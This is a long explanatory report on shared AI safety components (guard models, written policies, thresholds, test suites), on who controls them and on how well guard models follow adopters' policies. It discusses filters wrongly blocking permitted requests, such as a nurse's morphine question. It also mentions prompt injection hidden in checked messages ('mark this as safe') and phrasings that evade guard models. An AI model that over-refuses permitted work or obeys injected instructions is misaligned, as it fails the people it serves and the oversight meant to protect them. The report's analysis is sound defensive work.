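# Shared AI safety components and who controls them

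## What is AI ethics middleware, and what would it mean to control it?

AI ethics middleware is software that sits between an AI system and the people or programs that use it, and applies safety or ethical rules to what passes through. The written rules, databases and tests behind the software usually count as part of it. In computing, "middleware" has long meant a layer that lets separately built programs work together. Ethics middleware also checks what they exchange. For example, a second program might check a bank chatbot's draft answer and show it to the customer only if it passes.

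Many institutions can share one such layer. A hospital, a school district and a tax office all need to stop a chatbot from giving instructions for suicide, and few such institutions could build a good filter alone. But whoever runs the shared filter decides what all their AI systems may say.

The term "AI ethics middleware" has no settled meaning and could apply to quite different things. Kulkarni and Ramanathan (2025), in *GRAILS*, describe a program that sits between an application and its database. They call it a framework, but it does the job of middleware. One part scores how far to trust the requester and how sensitive the data are, then looks up a restriction for that pair of scores. The other part applies the restriction before any data are returned. They tried it on public statistics from the Indian state of Karnataka. A requester with a moderate trust score gets masked or coarsened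 figures for the number of male prisoners, but unaltered figures for barren land.

Kulkarni and Ramanathan also propose a "Filtering Score", the average change across all cells of a table, from 0 (nothing altered) to 1 (everything hidden). They offer it as a gauge of compliance with ethical principles, which seems too generous because it measures only how much the program altered, and a badly chosen set of restrictions could score just as high as a good one. The ethical judgement is made by whoever writes the lookup table.

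Carnegie Council's *"Middleware" and Modalities for the International Governance of AI* (2023) uses the word to describe institutions instead. It proposes that, while a binding treaty on AI remains far off, intermediate bodies could connect existing efforts, much as middleware connects devices. These bodies might run a global database of AI incidents, draft policy templates, certify systems, or issue a "technology passport" that is stamped each time experts verify a system. The proposal raises but does not resolve the question of who would settle disputes among them. A third use, in *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026), puts an "abstraction layer" between ethical principles and the pipelines that engineers use to train and deploy models, so that much of the checking happens before a user enters a prompt. *AI Ethics by Design* (Šekrst, McHugh and Cefalù, 2024) describes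 a similar idea under another name, customisable "guardrails" that combine rules, policies and AI assistants.

A *safety component* is a separable part that checks, filters, logs or blocks an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions, and that works with more than one system. For the question of control, *AI ethics middleware* means safety components that several institutions share and that sit between a model and its users, tools or data. This definition takes the position of the components from GRAILS and the idea of sharing them from the Carnegie Council. An *adopter* is an institution that builds one of these shared components into its own systems. The *steward* is the body that maintains the component and decides on changes to it.

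### Middleware as a check on power

The hope that a middle layer could spread power out comes from an argument about social media. In January 2020, Stanford University's Program on Democracy and the Internet convened a group of scholars, led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, to study the scale and power of Google, Facebook, Amazon, Twitter and Apple. The program's *Report of the Working Group on Platform Scale* came out that November.

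The group argued that a few companies decide which news and opinions most people see, which gives unelected people political as well as economic power. It saw regulation as an awkward remedy because the First Amendment limits what the US government may tell platforms to show or remove. Fukuyama told ProMarket (2020) that he also thought middleware was better than antitrust remedies. The group therefore proposed inserting "an editorial layer" of competing outside companies between platform and user. One company might rate the credibility of news sources and another might filter product searches, and each user would choose which to use. Fukuyama cited NewsGuard as a firm already doing this. Its browser plug-in then rated more than 6,000 news and information sources.

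"We just want to reduce that power, not create an alternative source of power," he said in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021). Any shared safety component for AI has to meet the same standard, which is hard because a filter that everybody adopts looks a lot like an alternative source of power.

*The Future of Platform Power* (2021) replies to several critics who argued that middleware would not stem toxic content and might intensify it. Their objection concerns what users would choose. A separate article in ProMarket raised an objection that bears more directly on control. It argued that competition among middleware firms achieves little while the platform still decides who gets access to its data and still offers its own ranking. It proposed forcing platforms to open their interfaces on equal terms, banning them from running their own recommendation algorithms, and strengthening groups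 such as publishers and advertisers.

Hogg, DiResta and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware*, worked the idea out further after a symposium in April of that year, with Fukuyama among the contributors. They acknowledge that "middleware" has also meant tools which platforms buy in and use internally, and they set that sense aside. Theirs has four conditions. The middleware must be open, so that outsiders can connect to it and adapt it without undue restrictions. A third party must provide it, and not the platform. It must be composable, meaning that several providers exist and people can mix them. And the user must do the choosing. (Even within social media the definition remains in dispute: Isaac Brickman, in *A Taxonomy of Middleware*, calls Fukuyama's "helpful, but incomplete", since some middleware takes features away instead of adding them.)

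Their own examples show how little the conditions guarantee. Block Together, a 2015 tool for sharing lists of blocked accounts, stopped working after Twitter shut down the export of those lists. Block Party, which people paid for to keep harassers away, had to close its tool when it lost access to Twitter's interface. Both were third-party tools with willing users, but Twitter could still end them. Daphne Keller's contribution to *The Future of Platform Power* also sets out practical problems, such as who pays and what happens to the data of users' friends. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026), a study of custom feeds on the social network Bluesky, still leaves open whether middleware can compete with centralised recommenders.

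Hogg and colleagues say little about AI systems except that much of their discussion may soon apply to AI agents acting for users. Applying it to AI systems is harder than that suggests, because a different party chooses the filter. On Bluesky, people choose filters for their own feeds. When a hospital chooses a filter for its chatbot, patients are subject to it and cannot switch. Letting adopters such as the hospital choose may protect their independence, but it does nothing for the patient's.

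Unlike Twitter's users, the hospital can add a filter without asking the company that made the model, as long as its own staff decide how messages travel between the model and the chat window. If it bought the whole chatbot ready-made, it is in the same position as Block Party. A feed filter sorts posts that already exist, while a filter on an AI model has to evaluate text that nobody has seen before. If the model can act, the filter also has to evaluate each action before it happens. Someone with a badly filtered news feed can try another provider next week, but that would be too late for a patient whose chatbot withheld a warning about an overdose.

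### The kinds of component

Six kinds come up again and again.

- A guard model is an AI model whose only job is to label the inputs or outputs of another system as allowed or not allowed. A pupil asks a homework chatbot how to make chlorine gas, the guard model labels the question as not allowed, and the school's software shows a refusal.
- A rule engine applies explicit rules that people wrote out in advance. It might let an AI agent read invoices but hold any payment above 1,000 euros until a person approves it. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) translates social, legal and ethical rules into a formal model, which separate enforcer software then applies while an autonomous system runs. The engine in *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026) checks every output and action of an agent against permissions, privacy law and usage guidelines, and it can block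 the action, pass it to a human or, in extreme cases, shut the system down.
- A written policy is the text that says what a component should allow, flag or block: "The assistant may describe a medicine's side effects. It may not recommend a dose to a patient."
- A hash-sharing database is a shared list of digital fingerprints of known harmful files, against which members match uploads. One photo site finds an image of child abuse and adds its fingerprint, and the next site can block the same file automatically.
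- A test suite is a fixed set of inputs with a way of scoring the results, for instance 500 requests for help with a fraud and a count of how many the system refuses.
- Through an incident exchange, institutions tell each other about failures. A clinic reports that its chatbot invented a drug interaction, and other clinics check theirs. The global database that the Carnegie Council proposed, open to anonymous and identified reports, would be one.

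Written policies, test suites and incident exchanges fit the definition of middleware only loosely, since no live messages pass through them. This report still includes them because the policy determines what the guard model blocks, and the test suite determines which guard models buyers consider good. A party that controlled only those two could steer the other components without touching any software.

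### A test for control

One party controls a component if it can change, withdraw or degrade what adopters run without their consent, and adopters would find it too difficult to leave. This is a better test than ownership. Twitter, for example, did not need to own Block Together to stop it.

Control requires both the ability to change a component and adopters who cannot easily leave. A supplier who can change a component at will has little hold over adopters who can quickly switch to another. An adopter who cannot leave is still fairly safe for a while if nobody can alter what it runs. *Lock-in* means that leaving is too difficult or expensive to be a realistic option, and it depends on the adopter as much as on the component. For example, a ministry with forty engineers and a rural clinic with none can run the same guard model under the same licence, but only the clinic is locked in. The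 question of who controls a component may therefore have no single answer.

Ad blockers, a much older kind of filter between people and platforms, show why it matters who controls the filter. *Agentic AI* (2026) compares the community-governed uBlock Origin, on the Firefox browser, with Google's Chrome browser, which blocks only the ad formats that an industry coalition has designated unacceptable. uBlock Origin blocks a far wider range of advertising. The software does the same sort of job in both cases, and much of the difference comes from who decides what to block.

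A *control point* is any place where one party can change, withdraw or steer a component that others use. A shared safety component can have at least eleven control points. In the table, *weights* are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model behaves, and a *threshold* is the score above which a component acts.

| Control point | What its holder can do | What an adopter can do about it |
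|---|---|---|
| Code | Stop publishing it, or put new versions under a stricter licence | Continue from the last open version |
| Weights | Withhold the next version, or take the current one offline | Keep a stored copy and run that |
| Training labels | Decide which examples taught the model what "harmful" means | Relabel and retrain, or replace the model |
| Written policy | Redefine a category for everyone at once | Substitute its own text, if the component accepts one |
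| Defaults | Set the threshold and categories that most adopters never touch | Change the settings |
| Updates | Alter behaviour overnight | Refuse the update |
| Hosting | Raise the price, read the traffic, cut off access | Run the component on its own machines |
| Certifying test | Decide which components count as safe | Little alone; it needs a rival test that buyers and regulators accept |
| Name | Bar copies from using a name that buyers trust | Use another name and win the trust again |
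| Money | Attach conditions to funding, or end it | Help to pay, or find other funders |
| Maintainers | Hire the few people who understand the component | Pay or train others |

Adopters can change middleware's default settings, but Hogg and colleagues observe that most internet users rarely change the defaults on their social media, and they expect that dominant middleware providers could emerge for similar reasons. Institutions may be more careful than individuals, though a small one with no specialist on staff probably isn't. Hogg and colleagues also suggest metrics and certificates to keep providers honest, but admit that this leaves the question of "who decides" what the certificates require. A certifying body could end up with more power than any provider it certifies.

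An adopter has four ways out. It can refuse an update, which takes almost no effort at first but works only while the old version stays available. It can host the component itself, which removes the steward's control over hosting and updates but requires machines and staff. It can *fork* the component, which means starting or joining an independently maintained copy of an open project. Forking requires a licence that permits copying and people able to do the work, who are harder to find. Or it can replace the component with a rival, if a compatible one exists. These options can help even adopters who never use them, since a steward who knows that adopters could leave has a reason to listen to them. The threat has to be credible, though, and a right to fork gives adopters little influence if none of them has the resources to use it.

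Suppose a hospital gives its ward staff an AI assistant. Each question goes to a vendor's service, where a guard model scores it from 0 to 1 for likely harm. The service blocks any question that scores above a threshold of 0.8. A palliative-care nurse asks about the maximum dose of morphine, and the question scores 0.7, so the service allows it. Then a school complains to the vendor that the filter is too lax, and the vendor lowers the threshold to 0.6 for all customers. When the nurse asks the same question the next morning, the service blocks it because of a change that nobody at the hospital agreed to and perhaps nobody there knew about.

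The vendor meets the first half of the test. It has just changed the component, and it could also withdraw it by closing the service or degrade it by quietly putting a smaller, cheaper model behind the same address. The second half, whether the hospital could reasonably leave, depends on details that nobody checked when it signed the contract. Suppose the hospital's software works only with this vendor's labels, the contract has eleven months left, and switching would take two engineers four months when the hospital employs one. Switching would then be too great a burden for the hospital, so the vendor controls the component.

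Now suppose that the guard model has *open weights*, meaning that anyone may download and run it, though the training data may remain secret. The hospital runs the model on its own machine and sets the threshold back to 0.8, and the nurse gets her answer. The vendor can no longer change what the hospital runs or switch it off, though the licence may let the vendor revoke the right to use it, so it is worth having a lawyer check the terms.

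Two control points, the training labels and the updates, stay where they were. The morphine question still scores 0.7 because the people who labelled the training examples marked most talk of opioid doses as drug misuse. Raising the threshold would let the nurse's question through, along with any harmful text that scores 0.7. To fix the fault itself, the hospital would have to retrain the model on its own examples, which amounts to a fork. People also keep finding new phrasings that get past a guard model, and if the developer repairs only the hosted version, the hospital's unchanged copy protects a little less each month. Although nobody has degraded the copy, this still seems to be a weaker form of control, at least until someone other than the developer can make the repairs. The hospital also now needs someone on call in case the guard model crashes at night, which used to be the vendor's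 responsibility.

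## How does a safety component work, and who writes the rules it applies?

The hospital's ward assistant has so far only answered questions. Suppose the hospital also lets it write draft entries in patients' records, which makes it an agent. The palliative-care nurse asks what the maximum dose of morphine is and tells the assistant to note the answer in a patient's file. Safety components can check her request when it arrives, the answer once the model has drafted it, and the entry when the agent tries to write it to the file. The model that drafts the answer also has rules from its training.

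### The path of a request

The input check examines the nurse's message before the model processes it. It can stop a plainly harmful request early, which saves the computation needed to produce an answer. But it has no information about who typed the message unless the hospital's software passes that along, and it can't take the model's reply into account because the reply doesn't exist yet. Someone who spreads a harmful request over five innocent-looking messages may get past a check that examines each message separately.

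The model comes next. Its developer has trained it to refuse some requests and answer others cautiously. Organisations that use a model have no control over the principles behind this training (*Granite.Trust Policy Tools*, 2026), and the descriptions of those principles are typically vague. The hospital can add written instructions, which rank below the model developer's rules and above the nurse's in what *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) calls a "prompt stack". The review covers 287 papers on such instructions and finds contradictory claims about what the instructions can achieve. Several of the studies suggest that models follow values chosen in advance, such as helpfulness, more reliably than values that a user defines.

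A filter can only remove content, so if the model refuses to discuss opioid doses, no setting of the input or output check will get the nurse her answer.

The output check reads the draft answer, usually together with the question, so it can catch a harmful answer to a harmless question, which the input check cannot. It cannot verify the stated dose unless someone has connected it to a drug database, and it cannot detect what the reader does next. It also takes time. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that OpenAI sometimes runs its own checker in the background so that users do not have to wait, and steps in if the checker finds something unsafe. Users may therefore read unsafe content before the company steps in, which may be tolerable for an insult but is less so for a lethal dose.

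An agent acts by sending a tool call, a short structured command to another program, such as "add this line to record 4471". Checking a single call reveals exactly which file, account or network address the agent is about to access, but not why. Several calls that the rules permit individually may also add up to something the rules were meant to prevent.

Writing the rule ("never change a prescription") into the agent's own instructions would be simpler than adding the last check, but Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentPolicyForge* that this does not reliably prevent violations. They ran tool calls in working test environments, recorded what each call did, and used the results to train a separate guard model on ten families of policy. Compared with instructions alone, the guard reduced the share of successful attacks by 40–44% in relative terms and rejected fewer harmless calls.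 If 50 of 100 attacks succeeded with instructions alone, 28 to 30 would still succeed with the guard.

### From a score to a blocked question

A guard model follows the same steps wherever it is used. It judges a text against a policy that it either receives in writing or learned in training, and produces a score, which was 0.7 for the morphine question. Other software compares the score with the threshold, then lets the text through, blocks it, replaces it with a standard refusal, or sends it to a person. Finally, that software writes a log entry. Without the entry, the hospital's staff might never learn that the nurse had asked a question and received no answer.

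Someone also has to decide what happens when the guard model returns nothing usable. *OwlSight* (2026), which compares several guard models, treats an empty or unreadable verdict as "fail-closed", in effect as an alarm. On a hospital ward at night, it might be safer not to treat such a verdict as an alarm.

In the older kind of guard model, the people who label the training examples set many of the rules it applies. OpenAI describes how developers label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under a policy, and the model learns to distinguish the two. The model isn't given the policy itself. If the labellers mark most discussion of opioids as unsafe, the model learns to do the same, even if the policy was meant to allow it.

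Such a filter can have good accuracy figures and still be wrong most of the time when it blocks a request. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful and 999,000 are harmless. If its guard model catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones, it blocks 900 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones. Only about 8% of the 10,890 blocked requests are harmful.

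This is mostly because harmful requests are rare. If a tenth of all requests were harmful, the same guard model would be right in about 91% of its blocks. A filter that does well on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples can still be wrong in most of its blocks at a hospital, where very few requests are harmful.

Moving the threshold changes the rates of both kinds of error. The middle row of the table is the case above, and the other two rows use invented rates to show the direction of the change.

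| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (catches 80%, wrongly blocks 0.2%) | 800 | 200 | 1,998 | 29% |
| Middle (catches 90%, wrongly blocks 1%) | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Low (catches 95%, wrongly blocks 3%) | 950 | 50 | 29,970 | 3% |

Going from the high threshold to the middle one stops 100 more harmful requests and wrongly blocks 7,992 more harmless ones, or about 80 for each harmful request stopped. The next step down wrongly blocks about 400 for each. Whoever sets the threshold, even just by changing 0.8 to 0.6, decides how many nurses may go without an answer in order to stop one poisoner. Wrongly blocking 400 harmless requests may be reasonable to stop instructions for a biological weapon, but doing so to stop a swear word would be absurd. A vendor that sets one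 threshold for all its customers makes this choice for hospitals and schools alike.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) shows that for some policies, no program can decide every case. Under the paper's assumptions, a guard that enforces such a policy and never lets a forbidden output through must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The theorem is about possible texts, and it does not show that any of the blocked ones would have been useful. The paper's more practical point is that withholding information can do harm, so a system can comply perfectly with its policy and still be unsafe.

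A second check on the requests that the first one flags can prevent many wrong blocks. OpenAI does this for subjects such as biology and self-harm, where small, fast classifiers pick out the relevant material and a slower model examines it. In the worked example, the second check would receive 10,890 requests, of which 8% are harmful, compared with 0.1% of all requests. If it had the same error rates as the first check and made its mistakes independently, it would still block 810 of the 900 harmful requests but only about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. In practice the gain is probably smaller, because a phrase that misleads one model often misleads another. Human reviewers could do the second check instead, but at two minutes a case they would need 363 hours.

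### Built-in categories and written policies

Many guard models come with a *hazard taxonomy*, a fixed list of the categories of harm they recognise, so an adopter starts with a definition of harm that somebody else wrote. Two well-known lines are Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma. The first Llama Guard had six categories written by Meta, and later versions follow a list of hazards from the industry consortium MLCommons. *OwlSight* used Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, and the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma.

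A model that has learned one set of rules does not easily switch to another. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) trained image-filter models under each of five policy levels and tested them under all five. Models trained at either extreme did markedly worse on the other levels.

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model that reads a written policy each time it runs. It comes in two sizes, with roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, and has open weights and a permissive licence. The adopter supplies a policy and a piece of content, and the model returns a verdict and its reasoning. The adopter can change the rules by editing the policy. The model is an open version of OpenAI's internal tool Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments.

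Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* calls "prebaked", learned their judgment mainly from a fixed list of rules, but they can accept a new one. For its comparison, *OwlSight* gave Llama Guard a custom category through the official template and used the nearest equivalent in ShieldGemma.

The guide recommends that a policy have four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and does not violate it, and a few borderline examples. It suggests 400 to 600 tokens (words or parts of words), roughly a page, although the model can handle about 10,000. Adding more policies to the same request slightly lowers accuracy. OpenAI's sample policy on dangerous activities, in the same guide, is much longer than the recommended length, so the advice may be hard to follow for any subject with many exceptions.

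In its simplest set-up, the model returns only a 0 or a 1, with no score to apply a threshold to, so the wording of the policy sets how strict it is. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) asked four small general-purpose models to judge records of agents' behaviour under a strict policy and a lenient one that covered the same risks. The lenient version might replace "any violation" with "clear and significant violations". Switching to it changed between 32% and 71% of the verdicts, nearly always in the expected direction, so the models did respond to the policy.

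The models also changed their verdicts when Weng and colleagues rewrote a policy without altering its meaning. Up to 9.1% of verdicts flipped in excess of the variation from rerunning the same text. Moving an exception to the front of the policy had the largest effect in three of the four models. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no such excess. Although these were general models rather than dedicated guards, an adopter would be wise to rerun its tests after rewriting a policy.

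### How well the models follow a policy

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard by giving it several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if the model labelled the content correctly under every policy. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the larger model did this 46.3% of the time, the smaller one 43.6%, and the "thinking" version of GPT-5 43.2%.

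The measure is strict because a model must get every policy in a test right. If each test involved ten policies and the errors were independent, a model that was right 93% of the time on each policy would get all ten right in only 48% of tests. A model that fails about half the tests can therefore still be right on most individual policies, and it is impressive for a small specialised model to keep up with GPT-5. But OpenAI ran the test internally and used its own answer key, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would handle a hospital's policy. Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI has not released, had the best score, 52.2%.

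OpenAI says a model that reasons from a written policy has two main limits. It can perform worse than classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples, and its reasoning takes enough time and computing power to make checking everything on a large platform difficult. OpenAI also warns that the written-out reasoning can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy the model was supposed to apply. This could mislead an adopter who audits decisions by reading that reasoning.

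An outside test, *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), produced less encouraging results. It paired 1,000 conversations with policies that averaged between 16 and 33 rules, depending on the level of difficulty. Each model had to name every rule that a conversation broke, typically about six. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model found the exact set in 38.6% of cases when the rules stood alone, 2.0% when the policy also had exceptions and conditions, and 0.2% when the researchers rewrote the policy around invented concepts so that the model could not rely on what it already knew about safety. GPT-5.5 reached 54.0%, 35.3% and 12.9% on the same three levels.

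Real policies have exceptions ("no doses, except to ward staff"), so the second figure probably matters most to an adopter. Asking about one rule at a time, with the relevant context already arranged, is a partial remedy. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it raised the larger gpt-oss-safeguard from 2.0% to 42.3% on that level, but it takes many more runs for each conversation. A hospital that only needs to know whether to block a message, not which six rules it broke, should also do better than these figures.

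### Does a written policy give the ethics back to the adopter?

OpenAI claims that "the developer always decides what policy to use". The developer is whoever builds the application, such as the hospital. There is a good case for this. The morphine question scored 0.7 because of how strangers had labelled the training examples, and the hospital would have had to retrain the model to correct that. With a policy that the model reads at run time, the hospital can write "questions about opioid doses from ward staff are allowed" and test the change the same afternoon. A lawyer, a nurse or a patient can read that sentence and object to it, which they cannot do with a model's weights. If the hospital runs the model on its own machine, OpenAI cannot change the policy or the model.

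The claim holds only to the extent that the model follows the written policy. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested this in *LPG* by taking conversations that broke a rule, deleting only that rule from the policy, and checking whether the verdict changed to "safe", as it should. A general model, Qwen3-4B, changed its verdict 64% of the time, and a version that reasons before answering did so 82% of the time. DynaGuard, a guard model built to follow custom policies, did so only 36% of the time, so in most cases it still flagged conversations that the policy no longer prohibited. Reordering the rules also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy, from about 82% to 74%.

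Li and colleagues did not run this test on gpt-oss-safeguard, and newer models may do better. But *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found a similar weakness in image filters, which often recognise risky pictures but do not consistently change their decision when the policy changes. An adopter who writes the rules can still get decisions that partly reflect the values of whoever trained the model.

The person whose message the guard is checking may also try to change the rules by hiding an instruction such as "mark this as safe" in the message. To counter this, *AdaGuard* (2026) puts the policy in a trusted slot and the material under review in a separate, untrusted one. This helps only if the model ignores instructions in the untrusted slot. In an OpenAI test with user messages designed to trick the model into breaking a higher-ranking instruction, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model followed the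 higher-ranking instruction only 51% of the time. The test used a chat setting, which OpenAI does not recommend for this model, so the rate may differ in ordinary filtering.

In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) object to giving a language model a policy as a prompt. They write about social media, where platforms and volunteer communities could use such models to apply their rules. They argue that communities that think they are writing hard rules are really adding one instruction to a stack in which others rank higher. This objection applies mainly to hosted, general-purpose models. If an adopter runs an open-weight guard on its own machine, nobody else's instructions rank above its own at run time. A clinic that rents an open-weight guard such as gpt-oss-safeguard might still have its rules outranked, because OpenAI trained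 that model to follow a ranking of instructions in which hosting companies and application developers can each set guardrails at their own level.

Their other objection is harder to answer. Moderators argue over difficult cases, members appeal, and the rules change as the community does. If a model applies the rules, the volunteers stop doing the work that taught them how the rules fit real cases, and they may start rewording the rules to suit the model. OpenAI's guide already asks for some of this when it advises policy writers to avoid "generally" and "usually". Those words are often how a policy leaves room for judgment. (The guide does recommend sending ambiguous cases to a person.)

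Neumann and colleagues conclude that, because a model cannot take responsibility for a decision, it should only assist human moderators. That could work on a forum, where a post can wait an hour for review. A hospital ward assistant answers in seconds, so a person cannot review every verdict. The most the hospital can realistically do is name someone who is responsible for the policy and hears complaints about it.

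#### The pull of ready-made policies

Writing a policy takes skills that a small institution may not have. In March 2026, OpenAI published a set of teen-safety policies for gpt-oss-safeguard through the ROOST Model Community, a forum run by a non-profit that maintains open safety tools. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) lists six areas that the policies cover: graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous activities and challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. Outside organisations, including Common Sense Media and everyone.ai, contributed to the policies.

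The policy on dangerous activities shows how many moral decisions such a text contains. It allows the question "Where can I buy Benadryl?" but not the same question with the word "challenge" in it, because that suggests an online dare to take an overdose. It also forbids instructions for piercing an ear at home, even with safety steps. Many parents would agree with that rule, but a youth worker who knows that some teenagers will do it anyway might prefer them to use a sterile needle, and would have to notice the rule and change it.

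OpenAI calls the policies "a starting point", encourages developers to adapt them, and says they do not reflect the full extent of its internal policies or safeguards. A school that adopts them unchanged may therefore not have the same protection as OpenAI's own products. The policies also do not give OpenAI control in the sense used here, because anyone may copy and edit them and OpenAI cannot change a copy that a school already runs. Everyone.ai has since written a policy on chatbots that encourage exclusive attachment or overreliance.

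OpenAI still has influence because most people keep default settings, and an institution without a policy writer has a strong reason to do so. The defaults in other guard models have the same influence. *SingGuard* (2026) accepts custom policies, but its default policy has 27 categories under eight headings, one of which is politically sensitive content. An adopter who keeps that default may be filtering political content without having decided to.

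### Giving affected people a say

The possible rule-writers discussed so far are a model developer, a vendor and an adopter, which leaves out the patients, pupils and forum members subject to the filter. For example, the outside contributors OpenAI names for its teen-safety policies are expert organisations, and its announcement does not mention consulting teenagers.

*PolicyPad* (2025) treats drafting a written policy as a collaborative exercise. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) tries to reduce the human labour this takes. In an experiment with people and AI agents, a model drafts a policy as a set of priorities with percentages, then revises it in response to representatives' opinions. The model is instructed to make "real changes", usually moving at least one priority by ten percentage points or more unless people clearly favour the current draft.

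That instruction stops the model from acknowledging feedback without revising the draft. But because the model was instructed to change something, a changed draft is poor evidence that the feedback influenced it. A better test would be whether participants recognise their own views in the final text, and whether a different group would have produced a different text. An adopter could still ignore a text that passed this test. Patients would have more control if the hospital had to publish its policy, explain any departure from what they asked for, and let them challenge individual blocks. Neumann and colleagues want something similar for online communities.

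### Representing disagreement

People who help write rules or label examples will disagree, and the usual method hides this. Several annotators judge each example, and the model learns the majority's label as fact. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined the boundary between hateful and merely offensive posts in one dataset. Its results suggest that this training makes a model overconfident on the posts that divided the annotators. The paper only hypothesizes that the same happens in safety filters, and it notes that a two-to-one split may just mean that one annotator misread the post.

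Some of the disagreement seems to reflect real differences in values. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) builds a small model of each annotator's safety rules and finds that demographic groups differ systematically in what they prioritize. Keeping only the majority label would discard those differences.

Bielik Guard is a set of Polish safety filters trained on the share of annotators who put a text in a harmful category, which preserves their disagreement (*Bielik Guard*, 2026). If 45% of them found a post hateful, its training label is 0.45 rather than "harmless". A school could then block posts that score 0.4 or higher, while a debating forum using the same model could set the threshold at 0.7. To test the model, the developers had to turn the shares back into yes or no, and they used two different cut-offs. A text counts as harmful if at least 60% of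 annotators put it in the category, but the model flags it from a score of 0.5. If 55% of annotators object to a post and the model predicts that share perfectly, the test records a false alarm.

*SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) rates requests and responses on a five-step scale. Three guard models judge each one, and it counts as plainly safe or unsafe only if all three agree. The three middle steps record how the models differ. The scale helps find hard cases, but it measures disagreement only among the models, which may all fail to flag something many people would object to.

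*Beyond Binary Moral Judgment* (Aijaz, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records the reasons behind a judgment. It divides each case among three families of ethical theory: consequentialism (outcomes), deontology (duties and rights), and virtue ethics (character). The shares add up to 1, so withholding a diagnosis might be 0.5 about preventing distress, 0.3 about a duty to be honest, and 0.2 about what a caring doctor would do. The researchers report 88.89% accuracy on a benchmark of 450 cases, some of which a language model wrote because they could not find enough real ones. That figure measures how well the system identifies which theory fits a case, so a hospital would still have to decide whether to show the patient the answer.

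Any of these methods could change what the component does if the hospital added human review as a third option, alongside passing and blocking requests. The component could pass requests that score below 0.4, block those above 0.8, and send the rest to a person, who would see on the screen how the annotators were split. The morphine question, at 0.7, would go to that person. If 1% of a million requests fell in the middle range, someone would have to read 10,000 of them.

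## Can one safety component be swapped for another?

A hospital that cannot get the morphine rule changed can look for another guard model. Replacing a component is an adopter's strongest protection against its developer, because it ends the developer's control over code, weights, updates and hosting all at once. But it works only if the new component can do the old one's job.

Whether one safety component can replace another depends on three kinds of compatibility. Two components have the *same interface* if the surrounding software can call either one and read its reply without changes. They have the *same categories* if their hazard taxonomies match. They make the *same judgments* if they allow and block the same messages.

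Suppose the hospital tests a cheaper replacement for its current guard model. Both models accept a message as plain text and return "safe" or "unsafe" with a category. Their definitions of the "specialised advice" category are identical, covering medical, legal or financial advice that should come from a qualified professional. The nurse asks, "What is the maximum dose of morphine for a dying patient who already takes 60 mg a day?" The current guard allows the question because its labellers treated clinical wording as a sign that a clinician was asking. The replacement blocks it because its labellers treated any question about a particular patient's dose as a request for advice. Both verdicts fit the definition, which doesn't specify who is asking. The swap would produce no error message, so the hospital might not learn of the difference until the nurse reported it.

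### Matching the interface

The interface is the easiest of the three to fix. Mozilla.ai, an offshoot of the organisation behind the Firefox browser, publishes a software library for this called any-guardrail. *Introducing any-guardrail* explains that most guard models have their own way of preparing input and reading out results, which makes it hard to try several. The library handles those steps for each model, so a programmer can switch guards by changing a name in the code and supplying any settings the new one needs.

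Every guard then returns its result in the same format, described in the library's documentation under *Types*. The format has fields for a verdict, an explanation, a score and a list of categories, but a guard may leave some of them empty. According to *Taxonomy*, another page there, guards that give only a verdict or a category never fill in the score. If the hospital switched to one of those guards, it would have no score to compare with its threshold of 0.8.

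Even if two guards both give scores, they may need different thresholds. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares 19 guard models without using their scores, partly because hosted services such as Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail do not reveal them. It also reports no clear evidence that the scores from models such as Llama Guard are calibrated probabilities of harm. A 0.7 from one guard may therefore indicate the same risk as a 0.4 from another, and the hospital would have to run tests to find a new threshold.

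### Matching the categories

A common format can carry each guard's labels without translating them. In any-guardrail, Llama Guard's category codes and Azure's severity levels arrive in the same field, but Meta and Microsoft still define what they mean.

Swapping one guard model for another can cause errors even when both come from the same company. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* reprints the category lists of two NVIDIA guards. One has 23 categories and the other has 22, because it lacks the category "Other", so every later code is one lower. S21 stands for "Unauthorized Advice" in the longer list and "Illegal Activity" in the shorter one. If the hospital's software sent every S21 flag to a pharmacist, then after a swap from the longer list to the shorter one, the pharmacist would receive questions about crime, and the software would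 handle the medical ones under its S20 rule, which was written for copyright.

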